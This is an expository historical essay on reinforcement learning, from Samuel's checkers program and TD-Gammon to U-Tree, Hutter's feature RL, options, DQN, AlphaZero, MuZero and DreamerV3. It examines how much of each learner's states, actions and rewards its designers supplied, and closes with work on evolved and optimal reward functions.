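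Samuel's program clearly did learn, contrary to the complaint that it learned nothing. In the rat example, reward supplied two bits of information. Here, there are about 22 billion ways to select 16 features from 38, so the selection alone amounts to about 34 bits. The signs of the weights add 16 more, before we count their sizes. Many of these settings would have produced about equally good play, so the useful figure is lower, but the program found a good setting that Samuel did not know in advance. After 42 games in one series of tests, the most heavily weighted feature combined mobility with control of the centre.

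Samuel's checkers program could not invent features. He tried several abstract ways of scoring a position that ignored the usual concepts of checkers, but none worked. He granted that a program ought perhaps to generate its own features, but knew of no satisfactory scheme for it. He also could not program some of the concepts that experts seemed to use, because he could not define them well enough. He started his second series of tests with features that had done well in the first, and so passed on part of the earlier learning by hand.

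The "sense of direction" came mostly from the piece advantage, which the program could not alter. Samuel noted that if the sign of this term had been reversed, the program would only have become better and better at giving its pieces away. The fixed term also removes another danger, which he mentions in a footnote. The learning procedure adjusts the scoring so that earlier scores agree with later ones, and a score that counted the squares on the board would always agree perfectly because it would never change. Without a fixed goal, a program could have settled on such a score even with an excellent list of features.

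Samuel later replaced the weighted sum with tables that took combinations of features into account, but he still supplied the features himself. The program became much stronger, although he acknowledged in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it still could not outplay checkers masters.

### The pole and the 162 boxes

Samuel's program had a large stock of checkers knowledge to draw on. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes a learner that had far less. It had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, to which the pole was hinged, by pushing the cart left or right.

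Four numbers describe the situation: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. All four vary continuously, so a learner that uses a table cannot give every situation its own entry. The programmers therefore divided the cart's position into three ranges, its speed into three, the pole's angle into six and its rate of turning into three, which makes 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 162 boxes. Selfridge and colleagues, who used the same division in 1985, note that the system is always in exactly one box. The actions were two pushes of fixed strength. The only reward was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track.

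One part of the learner kept a preference for left or right in each box. Another part learned to predict failure from the box the cart was in. When the cart moved from a box with a bad forecast to one with a better forecast, the learner immediately counted the move as a success. It used these predictions to produce its own signal at every step, although the programmers had supplied only one signal, which came rarely.

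A fixed policy for this problem chooses a left or right push for each of the 162 boxes, so there are 2¹⁶² possible policies. The boxes don't favour any of them, and in that sense the learner did all of the balancing. But if the programmers had put poles leaning slightly left into the same box as poles leaning slightly right, no single push could have been right for both, and the learner would have been as stuck as the rat that cannot remember the light. If they had cut each of the four numbers into ten ranges, the learner would have had 10,000 boxes to learn about instead of 162. They made their cuts closest together near the upright position, where a small difference in angle matters most, and choosing those cuts required some knowledge of balancing poles.

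Selfridge and colleagues argued that a system is more powerful if it can discover how to reach a goal when somebody has specified only the goal. This fairly describes the pushes, which nobody specified, but it leaves out the boxes that programmers supplied. The goal of keeping the pole up can be stated without the boxes, and they don't specify which way to push, but they made the problem small enough to solve.

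### Backgammon with and without expert features

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, offers the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because he trained it both without expert features and with them. As Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes it, the program was a neural network that took in a board position and estimated the chances of each result. It played both sides of every game, always choosing the legal move with the best estimate. After each move it changed its weights w by the rule

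w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1, …, t

Y(t) is the estimate at step t, and ∇Y(k) shows how much a small change in each weight would have changed the estimate at step k. If the estimate has just risen, the rule changes the weights to raise the earlier estimates too. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly this correction fades for earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. The rule works much like Samuel's comparison of successive scores, except that it corrects the estimates against the game's result and needs no fixed term for piece advantage.

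TD-Gammon's network began with random weights and played so aimlessly at first that games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. In the first experiments, it received only the number of checkers at each location. Tesauro later added features he had designed for Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games. These features included the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit.

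| Program | What it received | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Neurogammon | Board, expert features, expert games | Strong intermediate |
| Network without expert features | Board only, 200,000 games against itself | About equal to Neurogammon |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | Board and expert features, games against itself | Lost 13 points in 51 games against top players |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | As 1.0, with more training and a deeper search | Lost 1 point in 40 games against a former world champion |

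The two upper rows count against the objection. The self-taught network played about as well as Neurogammon without the features or expert moves that Neurogammon was given. Its weights also formed patterns that looked to Tesauro like features a human might have designed. The network had at least begun to make features, whereas Samuel's program only chose among them. The supplied features still helped, since version 1.0, which had them, far surpassed Neurogammon. It is harder to tell how much they contributed to later progress, because version 2.1 also had more practice and searched further ahead.

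Tesauro called the experiments without expert features "completely knowledge-free", meaning that he had built in nothing about good play. That was true, but the way he described the board happened to make learning easier. In backgammon, a lone checker, called a blot, can be hit and sent back, while two or more checkers together hold their location, called a point. The input showed blots and points directly, so the network could represent "blots are bad" with little more than a negative weight. Tesauro found that the network learned simple weighted sums of this kind first, and that these were already enough to beat typical human beginners. He expected the same approach to do much worse in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on its relation to other pieces.

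The dice also helped because they forced the network into positions it would not otherwise have reached and ensured that even random play ended. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver report disappointment that attempts to repeat the success in Othello, Go and chess had failed. AlphaZero succeeded in chess and Go two decades later.

Even when TD-Gammon was given expert features, the experts cannot take all the credit for its play. For about thirty years, strong players had answered certain opening rolls by moving a single checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured moving one of the checkers at the far end of the board instead. Tournament players tried this, won with it, and by 1995 had almost entirely abandoned the old move. The programmer and any expert he might have asked would have got this judgment wrong, so it cannot have come from them.

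### How a network heard the verb "explain"

The most detailed argument about hidden help concerned a network that learned from correction instead of reward. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1985), Rumelhart and McClelland tried to explain why children first say "came", later say "comed", and then return to "came". Many linguists took the middle stage as evidence that the child has acquired a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland's network received the sounds of a verb, produced a past tense, and adjusted its connections to bring its output closer to the correct form. It went through a similar sequence, although nobody had programmed the rule into it.

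Before the network could learn, it needed a way to take in a word. Mozer explains the method with the verb "explain", which in his notation has the seven sounds e, k, s, p, l, A and n. The encoding breaks the word into overlapping groups of three, in which each sound appears with its neighbours and a dash marks the edge of the word:

–ek, eks, ksp, spl, plA, lAn, An–

"Explained" ends in a d sound, so its groups are the same except that And and nd– replace An–. The encoding then converts each group into triples of properties. One triple for An– is "voiced sound, voiced sound, end of word", where "voiced" means that the vocal cords vibrate. English adds a d sound after most voiced sounds and a t sound after most voiceless ones, as in "helped". To get the regular ending right, the network mainly had to strengthen the connections from triples with a voiced sound at the end of the word to the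 triples for a final d.

Rumelhart and McClelland's network did not have to learn that words have ends, that neighbouring sounds matter, or that voicing is relevant. Lachter and Bever (1988), in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning*, made these built-in distinctions their central criticism. They called them TRICS, for "the representations it crucially supposes", and concluded that the network had rule-based representations from the start. In Rumelhart and McClelland's own diagram, the part that encodes the sounds is fixed, and all the learning takes place in the connections after it.

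The network still had something to learn. The encoding marked which sounds were voiced, but it would have served equally well for an imaginary English in which voiced sounds took t and voiceless ones took d. Pinker and Prince, in a companion critique, complained that the network could learn rules found in no human language. If that is right, it is a serious fault in a theory of how children learn language, but it also means that the encoding left many possible rules open. Lachter and Bever allowed that such networks may describe how people form complex associations between structures that something else represents. Their objection is about how much credit the network deserves, and it is a strong one because Rumelhart and McClelland had offered the network as an alternative to the view that speakers store rules.

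MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, answered the critics with a revised model. A new model can show that a particular encoding was unnecessary, but it cannot easily show that models can do without encodings supplied by their designers, because its own encoding also comes from its designers. Seidenberg and Plaut, looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear who had won the debate. Roitblat has since used Lachter and Bever's argument against reinforcement learning.

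### Kepler's law from two columns of numbers

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made the same complaint about a much wider range of programs in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*. They argued that the hard part of thinking is forming a suitable description of a situation, and that much of AI began after a human had already formed one. One of their main examples was BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues that looked for laws in tables of measurements and rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

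BACON's method was simple. If two quantities rise together, try dividing one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, try multiplying them. Stop when something stays constant. With D for a planet's mean distance from the Sun and P for the time it takes to go round, both measured relative to the Earth's, the search goes like this:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
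| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those too and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

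Kepler took years to find this law. Chalmers and colleagues doubted that he would have needed that long if someone had given him the two columns of numbers and told him to look for a simple formula. He had to work out that these were the quantities to relate, at a time when people also looked for the pattern of the heavens in regular solids and musical harmonies. Qin and Simon had tested the easier version in 1990. They gave 14 people the two columns without saying what the numbers were, and four found the law. The ten failures suggest that the search isn't trivial. But four successes in a laboratory session suggest that it was a small part of what Kepler did, so BACON found the law without reproducing his discovery.

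The other main target of Chalmers and colleagues was the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that finds analogies between two descriptions, such as those of the solar system and the atom. Its input lists objects and relations, such as the Sun attracting a planet and the planet revolving around it. The program looks for the largest connected system of relations that the two descriptions share. Chalmers and colleagues objected that whoever wrote "attracts" and "revolves around" into both lists had already seen the analogy. The right description also depends on the comparison being made. DNA resembles a zipper if one thinks of its two strands, and a program's source code if one thinks of the information it carries.

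Kenneth Forbus, Dedre Gentner, Arthur Markman and Ronald Ferguson replied in 1998, in *Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception*. They argued that a model need not form and match descriptions in a single process. A program can match descriptions, revise them in light of the result, and match again. They also pointed out that the Structure-Mapping Engine had worked on descriptions that other programs had produced for other purposes. They then made the same charge against Copycat, the program that Hofstadter's group preferred. Copycat builds its descriptions as it goes, but only for analogies between short strings of letters, using concepts such as "successor" that its programmers had chosen for that narrow domain.

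The best answer to the charge of hidden help is descriptions made for another purpose, because nobody could have shaped them to fit the analogy. The charge largely fails where the engine received such descriptions, but it stands where a researcher wrote the examples by hand with the answer in mind. The point about Copycat is fair, but it only puts both sides in the same position. A long description of DNA could include both the strands and the information, and the engine would pick out whichever part had a counterpart in the zipper or the source code. It would have selected what was relevant, but only from what somebody had thought to include.

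### Dreyfus on learning from feedback

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had argued since the 1960s that human skill does not consist in applying rules to explicit facts. In his introduction to the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he treated reinforcement learning with more respect than he gave most of AI. He thought it had an advantage over training by correction, which requires a teacher who knows the right action in every situation. A reinforcement learner needs only feedback from the world, and that feedback changes when the world does.

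Dreyfus's doubts were about generalisation and relevance. Outside toy problems, a learner must treat new situations like old ones that resemble them, but any two situations are alike in some respects and different in others. He thought that people pick out the respects that matter because they have human bodies, needs and desires, and that a network without these would have no reason to generalise as people do. On this view, a reinforcement learner could still learn some things, but its learning would fail where it depended on recognising which similarities matter to people.

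TD-Gammon is an awkward case for the prediction. At normal length, 200,000 training games contain about 11 million positions, out of more than 10²⁰ possible ones, so nearly every position in a serious game was new to the network. It had no body or desires, yet it generalised well enough to change how experts played. But in backgammon, nearby positions usually have similar values, and the rules define winning. An infant learning to use a spoon has neither advantage, and Dreyfus was mostly concerned with skills of that kind.

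## Programs that learn their own states and actions, 1995 to 2025

A learner can use reward to work out which similarities matter. It can treat two situations as one state if they lead to the same rewards whatever it does, and otherwise it needs to tell them apart. In the mid-1990s Andrew McCallum, then at the University of Rochester, built this idea into a program called U-Tree. U-Tree is the most direct technical reply to the objection, because if the learner can build its own states, the designer no longer has to know in advance that the light predicts the arm.

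### U-Tree at the junction

U-Tree starts with a single state, so at first it treats every situation alike. It records every observation, action and reward in order. As it learns, it builds a tree of questions, such as whether there is a wall ahead or which action it took one step ago. To find its current state, the program follows the answers from the top of the tree to the end of a branch, called a leaf. Each leaf is one state, with its own table entries.

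The program in McCallum's *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* grows its tree by trying out further questions below each leaf and sorting its stored experiences by the answers. If a statistical test shows that the rewards that followed differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, the program splits the leaf and makes the question a permanent part of the tree.

Suppose that the rat already distinguishes the junction from the foot of the maze, and has turned left at the junction ten times, five times after each light. Its rewards for those turns are five 1s and five 0s. Sorting them by which light was on one step earlier gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. If the light made no difference, there would be 252 equally likely ways to arrange the five 1s among the ten turns, and only two of them would separate the 1s from the 0s completely by light. The probability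 of such a separation is 0.8%, so with a threshold of 1% the program splits the junction into two states. The entries then rise towards 1, as they did when the designer included the light in the state.

At the foot of the maze, where the rat can see the light, U-Tree leaves it out of the state. Walking up leads to the same rewards after either light, so distinguishing between the lights there never passes the program's test for differences in reward. U-Tree therefore includes the light in the state only where the rat can no longer see it and has to remember it, which few designers would have thought of doing.

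U-Tree also reduces the problem of irrelevant details. A designer who stores every detail multiplies the number of states by including twenty irrelevant yes-or-no details, while U-Tree only has twenty more questions to test. An irrelevant question can still pass by luck. If each has a 1% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the twenty passes.

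Combinations of details are harder to find. Suppose that left is the right turn only when the light and a tone agree. Neither predicts anything alone, so neither question passes. McCallum's program can look several questions deep to find such combinations, but with 21 details there are 210 pairs and 1,330 triples to check. A clue from many steps back is also hard to find if nothing in between leads the tree to grow in that direction.

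McCallum tested U-Tree in a highway simulation, where it steered a car among slower and faster trucks. It lost 10 points for scraping a slow truck and 1 point whenever a fast one honked behind it, and otherwise gained 0.1 for each step of clear progress. The sensors had over 2,500 possible readings, and in some situations the program needed to remember three of them. Always storing the last three would have required 2,500³, or more than 15 billion, states. U-Tree used 143, and drove better than a set of rules that an expert had written in two hours.

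Two hours is not long, so beating those rules shows little about how well the program drove. The drop from 15 billion states to 143 is better evidence of what it learned. But the sensors already reported whether the car's gaze was on a truck, the road or the shoulder, and one of the five actions was "shift into the lane I am looking at". McCallum's program learned which of these readings to use and remember, but it didn't have to discover trucks or lanes.

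Unlike Tolman's rats, a U-Tree learner would have had only one state throughout the days without food, because no question can help it predict differences in reward when there is no reward. It can find the states that matter for a reward it already receives, but not those that will matter only for a later reward.

### Scoring every possible set of states

Marcus Hutter, at the Australian National University, generalized the idea in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009). He describes extracting good states from raw observations as an art that takes designers a lot of work, and sets out to automate it. He considers any rule Φ (phi) that assigns a state to each possible history of observations, actions and rewards. Examples include U-Tree's trees, a rule that keeps only the latest observation, and one that keeps the whole history.

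To compare these rules, Hutter gives each a cost, measured in bits:

Cost(Φ) = CL(states, given actions) + CL(rewards, given states and actions) + CL(Φ)

CL stands for code length, the fewest bits needed to write something down. A sequence of fair coin flips takes one bit per flip, while a sequence of all heads takes almost none. If Φ produces too few states, the rewards look random and the second term is large. If it produces too many, the first term grows, because each state comes with its own probabilities to write down. The third term is smaller for simpler rules. The best Φ has the lowest total.

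Hutter's small example has one action, so the learner only has to predict. At each step it sees a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and gets a reward equal to twice the previous flip plus the present one. The best state is therefore the last two flips. His formulas, which leave out the third term and small constants, give these costs:

| What the state contains | Number of states | Cost after 20 steps | Cost after 1,000 steps |
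|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 46.5 | 2,015 |
| Last flip | 2 | 53.3 | 2,036 |
| Last two flips | 4 | 47.9 | 1,096 |
| Last three flips | 8 | 72.9 | 1,279 |

After 1,000 steps, the correct four-state model scores much better than the alternatives. After only 20 steps, a learner with no memory scores slightly better, which is reasonable because there is too little data to justify four states.

The table also shows why finding a good Φ is harder than recognising one. Remembering two flips is by far the best, but remembering one has a higher cost than remembering none, however long the learner waits. Hutter's simplest search method changes one state at a time, so it has to go through the one-flip rule to reach the two-flip rule. It always accepts a change that lowers the cost, and accepts one that raises it by d bits with probability 2⁻ᵈ. At step 1,000, moving from no flips to one raises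 the cost by about 21 bits, so the search accepts that change about once in two million attempts, compared with about once in 110 at step 20. Hutter's agent starts searching at once, which helps, but he considers inventing good candidates for Φ the most challenging part of the task.

Hutter places no limit on the observations, which can be camera images, but he assumes a small, finite list of actions and admits that this is restrictive. He leaves the rewards unchanged because they determine which details are relevant. He notes that a tiny difference between two images doesn't matter to someone driving a car but matters greatly to someone buying a painting that may be a copy.

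### Sequences of actions as single choices

A learner that can choose only among muscle commands may never find the sequence that earns its first reward, even if its states are good. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, showed how a learner can treat such a sequence as one choice, which they called an option. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open.

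An ordinary action is then just an option that lasts one step, so the learner can compare the two directly. Q-learning needs only a small change. If option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and stops in state s′, the learner makes the correction

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where r₁ to r_k are the rewards received along the way. With an option for each turn, the rat needs about two trials to get its first reward. But somebody, or something, has to find the options first.

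One way to discover options is to look for doorways. Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, describes a method of Özgür Şimşek's that calculates how often each state lies on the shortest path between two others. If a single doorway joins two rooms of nine squares each, there are 153 pairs of squares outside the doorway. In 81 of those pairs the squares are in different rooms, so every shortest path between them goes through the doorway. A corner square lies on very few shortest paths. The learner therefore makes the doorway a subgoal, gives itself an artificial reward for reaching it, and learns a policy for getting there by ordinary reinforcement learning. The option can start wherever that policy succeeds.

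This method needs no outside reward, so it could have been useful to Tolman's rats. But it relies on the designer's assumption that places often passed through are good places to aim for. In the rat's T-shaped maze, the method would pick the junction and produce an option for walking up to it. It would not produce "go left" or "go right", because each arm is a dead end and lies on no path between other places. The learner also needs a map of its states before it can find the doorways in it, and a rat that could only issue muscle commands would have to explore a great many bodily positions to build one.

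Konidaris reports evidence that badly chosen options can slow learning, and that even a simple version of choosing the best ones is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. A learner with one task has to make up for the effort of finding options within that same task, so it has little to gain. A learner that expects many tasks may gain more, but it has to guess which options will be useful later. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) proposes that a good simplification should still allow nearly the best behaviour, be efficient to learn, and save time in learning or planning. Methods for finding options struggle to meet the second requirement.

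### Konidaris's dilemma

Konidaris argues that a generally intelligent agent needs rich senses and many possible movements, because otherwise it could attempt only a few kinds of task. But those senses and movements also make most tasks unmanageable. A robot that looks at a chessboard through a camera receives millions of numbers, which change with the lighting, the angle and the style of the pieces, and it can act only by driving the motors in its joints. To learn chess in practice, it needs to represent the board as 64 squares, each empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece, and its actions as moves such as "pawn from e2 to e4".

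Describing a chess position by what is on each square takes about 237 bits (64 × log₂ 13), while one colour photograph of a million pixels takes 24 million. Nobody can build the right description into a general agent beforehand, since it would need different ones for chess, juggling and booking a flight. Evolution can't have given people a built-in description of chess either. Konidaris concludes that the agent must be able to make a description for each new problem, and that most research in the field skips this step by starting with a problem already stated as a Markov decision process.

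Konidaris is right that AlphaZero, a chess program whose designers gave it a description of the board, has not solved the robot's problem of making its own description. It is less certain that making a description must be a separate ability, as he argues. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and its choice depends only on the last one. Konidaris thinks that such networks probably succeed partly because the layers form a more useful description of the input. If so, a learner might acquire its description while it learns to act, without solving the problem of formulation separately.

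His own work with a robot starts from actions. Given skills such as opening a cupboard, the robot learned which conditions had to hold before each skill would work and what the skill changed. For instance, the robot had to be standing in front of the cupboard with its arms folded away, and afterwards the cupboard was open. It could then use these conditions as its states. Starting from skills has an advantage, because a learner that invents its states first may have no way of getting from one to another. But the method needs skills to begin with, so it depends on discovering good options, which is a hard problem.

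### What four programs received

The most famous learning programs of the following decade used neural networks instead of trees or searches over Φ. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built DQN, AlphaZero and MuZero. DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, learned to play old Atari video games with a network that estimated the Q-learning entries from the picture on the screen. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues published in 2020, extended AlphaZero's method to games whose rules it was not given. Danijar Hafner and colleagues published DreamerV3 in *Nature* in 2025, after testing it on more than 150 tasks. The best known of these is finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft.

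| Program | Input | Actions | Reward | Rules | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Last four screens, reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels | Joystick positions and fire button, up to 18 in all | Change in the game's score, reduced to −1, 0 or 1 | None | At least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games |
| AlphaZero | Grids showing each kind of piece over the last eight positions, and special rules such as castling | Every legal move, from 4,672 possible moves in chess | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | All of them | Won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program |
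| MuZero | Similar grids for board games, screens for Atari | Legal moves in the present position, or joystick positions | Result of the game, or score | None for looking ahead | Matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set a record on 57 Atari games |
| DreamerV3 in Minecraft | 64 × 64 colour image, list of items carried, health and hunger | 25 actions, some of which make a tool in one step | 1 for each of 12 milestones, with small changes for health | None | First to collect diamonds without human examples |

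DQN received the least help with its description of the situation. Nobody specified which pixels were the ball or the bat, and the same network design and learning rule served for all 49 games. But Mnih and colleagues decided how much history DQN could use. They gave it the last four screens, because a single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Hutter had used the same point about physics as an example of a good Φ. Four screens were still too few for DQN to detect that a light had gone out a minute earlier.

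AlphaZero shows what a learner can do once it has the right squares and moves. Stockfish, like Samuel's checkers program, judged positions by features that programmers had designed, such as pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero started from random weights and received no such features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and found all twelve of the most common human openings by itself. It examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been judging them better.

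Silver and colleagues also tried listing all the chess moves in one long row instead of arranging them on the grid of the board. Training was slightly slower, but the result was almost the same. This counts a little against the objection, because it suggests that the designers didn't have to find one clever encoding. But both encodings were lists of chess moves, so neither would have helped a robot that had to pick up a pawn.

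MuZero learned its own states. To look ahead, AlphaZero used the rules to work out the position after each move it considered. MuZero instead learned to turn its input into a set of numbers and to predict how those numbers would change after an action. The numbers were trained only to predict the reward, the eventual result and good moves, and did not have to represent the board. This resembles Hutter's idea of keeping what predicts reward, with a network in place of a search over Φ. MuZero was still given the legal moves in the actual position, but not in the future states it predicted.

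DreamerV3 also learns to predict what will follow its actions, and it practises on situations it has predicted. In Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond must first collect wood, make tools from it, use them to dig stone, and later mine and smelt iron for a better pickaxe. DreamerV3 learned this sequence from images and a list of its possessions, with a new landscape in each game. The same settings worked for its other tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots.

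But its designers also gave it a reward the first time in each game that it reached any of 12 milestones, from a log to the iron pickaxe and then the diamond. To take an invented figure, if random play completed each stage once in a hundred attempts, a learner rewarded only for the diamond would succeed by chance once in 100¹², or 10²⁴, attempts. A learner rewarded at every stage can master one before it has to find the next. Hafner and colleagues rightly claim that they used no human games and no sequence of graded lessons, but the list of milestones came from people who knew how to get a diamond. The designers also made blocks break faster, because an untrained program is unlikely to hold down a key for long enough to break them at normal speed.

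Without such help, DQN scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must climb ladders, cross a room and avoid a skull before scoring anything. DQN received the screen images and could choose any joystick position, but it hardly ever reached a reward from which it could learn.

### Marcus on the blank slate

Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus disagreed. He treats thinking as the product of built-in procedures, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. AlphaZero started with the rules, the board, a built-in procedure for searching a tree of possible moves, and a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere on the board.

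The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Silver and colleagues say in their summary that the program received no knowledge of the games "except the game rules", and they list in detail how they used the rules and the grid. They use "blank slate" to mean that the program began with no knowledge of what good play looks like. Tesauro had called his backgammon network "knowledge-free" in much the same sense. Marcus means something stricter, and in his sense the phrase is clearly wrong. A reader who knew only the phrase might well think that AlphaZero had worked out how to play chess from watching a board.

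Marcus argues that AlphaZero succeeded partly because of what its designers built in. He points out that DQN was closer to a blank slate, since it had no rules, no special representation of each game beyond pixels, score and joystick, no extra training examples made from a game's symmetries, and no tree search. He suspects, without offering evidence, that DeepMind had tried DQN's method on Go and failed, and he infers that AlphaZero's additional structure made the difference. The inference is still plausible, because tree search had long been essential to strong Go programs, but the two systems differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each part contributed.

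Marcus's case is weaker for chess than for Go. A pattern of stones in Go means much the same in most parts of the board, which suits a convolutional network. In chess, a queen can cross the board in one move, and pawns behave differently on different rows. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that chess suited their network less, yet AlphaZero beat Stockfish with nearly the same settings as for Go. Its design was therefore less closely tailored to each game than Marcus suggests, though it needed a grid and a list of moves for each.

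MuZero then made part of Marcus's argument out of date. Marcus had written that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a game, and that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either existing program. Two years later MuZero played both, and learned how each game would respond to its moves. Marcus can fairly reply that MuZero kept AlphaZero's tree search and added machinery for learning a model. But MuZero did not need built-in rules for looking ahead, which he had considered the part most specific to each game.

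His point about flexibility has held up better. A person who learns Go can try a smaller board, or play to lose, without starting again. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that although one design learned three games, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The designers had to train a separate network for each game, with its own input and list of moves.

### What moved from the designer to the learner

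Of the three, states have shifted most from the designer to the program. Samuel chose 38 features and the designers of the pole-balancing program drew 162 boxes, while DQN, MuZero and DreamerV3 formed their own descriptions from screens. They did so within limits people had set, such as the size of the picture, and the descriptions are often narrow. *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the need for so much experience and the poor transfer to new tasks to a failure to form sufficiently general abstractions, but identifies no barrier in principle to doing better. The mildest version of the objection is that the theory leaves out where states come from. A partial answer is that the learner can find good states by keeping the distinctions that predict reward.

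Programs have taken over much less of the job of defining actions. With options, a learner can build larger actions out of smaller ones and discover some of the larger ones itself. But all four programs in the table chose from a list of actions that people had written. This matters little for Atari, because the joystick is part of the game and human players have to use it too. It matters more for Minecraft, where the list included a single action for making a pickaxe, which human players don't have.

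None of the four let the learner choose what to be rewarded for. The methods that find states could not have been used to choose this either, as Hutter's formula shows. If his learner could pick its rewards as well as its states, and tried to make the formula's total as small as possible, it could set every reward to 0 and put every situation into one state. There would be almost nothing to write down, so the total would be close to zero, and the learner would have no reason to do anything.

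## Explanations of where rewards come from, 1991 to 2024

A learner's rewards therefore have to come from something it can't alter. For an animal, the obvious candidate is evolution. Rats like sweet things, presumably, because rats that liked sweet things ate better and left more young. This is plausible, but you could explain any taste this way. At the start of the 1990s, David Ackley and Michael Littman, at the American research company Bellcore, wrote a program that put the idea to a test it could fail.

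### An inherited sense of what is good

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether a creature could learn if natural selection were its only feedback. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls and carnivores. Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network chose a move from what the creature could sense. The evaluation network turned the same sensations into one number, E, for how good the situation was. A creature inherited its evaluation network and kept it unchanged for life. It also inherited a starting point for its action network, but went on to change that network by learning from the reward

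r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

The creature became more likely to repeat what it had done if E had just risen, and less likely if E had fallen. Nobody specified what the creatures should value. A creature born with a high score for being near carnivores would learn to run towards them, and would probably leave no offspring to inherit that preference.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together kept populations alive better than either did alone. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) criticize their report for leaving out the learning rates and giving no statistical tests. They rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of creature, stopping every trial at 2,000 steps.

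| What the creatures had | Mean survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement, no network | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Evolution and learning combined still do best, but only by about 60 steps over learning alone, and evolution alone does worse than random wandering. The limit of 2,000 steps may have given selection too little time. Even so, the new figures only weakly support the idea that evolved rewards made the difference.

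Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, noticed that the creatures' evaluation network received health and energy as inputs, and that these two quantities decided which creatures died and which reproduced. Evolution therefore had little to discover beyond the fact that both were good. Batali and Grundy still accepted the general approach, and argued that something like it must be right. An animal might learn how to evaluate its actions, but another evaluation has to guide that learning. If that evaluation is also learned, it needs a further one to guide it, so at least one evaluation must not be learned.

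They therefore tried worlds in which no input revealed the answer. In one, the situation is a string of four binary digits, and each of four actions flips one digit. A string with exactly two 1s adds a point of fitness, one with three or four subtracts a point, and any other string has no effect. A creature isn't told that the number of 1s matters. In some of these worlds, the populations evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve their behaviour. The evaluations also had systematic errors, which often helped.

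### The best reward for a particular learner

It may seem odd that a creature could do better with a distorted measure of its own fitness than with an accurate one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explain why. They separate two functions that are easy to run together. A fitness function F gives one score to a whole life. A reward function r gives a score to each moment, and the learner sees only that. For a learner A, a set R of possible reward functions and a range of environments, the optimal reward function is

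r* = the r in R that maximises the expected value of F(h)

where h is the history of A's whole life in an environment drawn at random, learning from r. To find r*, one gives a reward function to many learners, lets them live, averages their fitness, and does the same for every other reward function.

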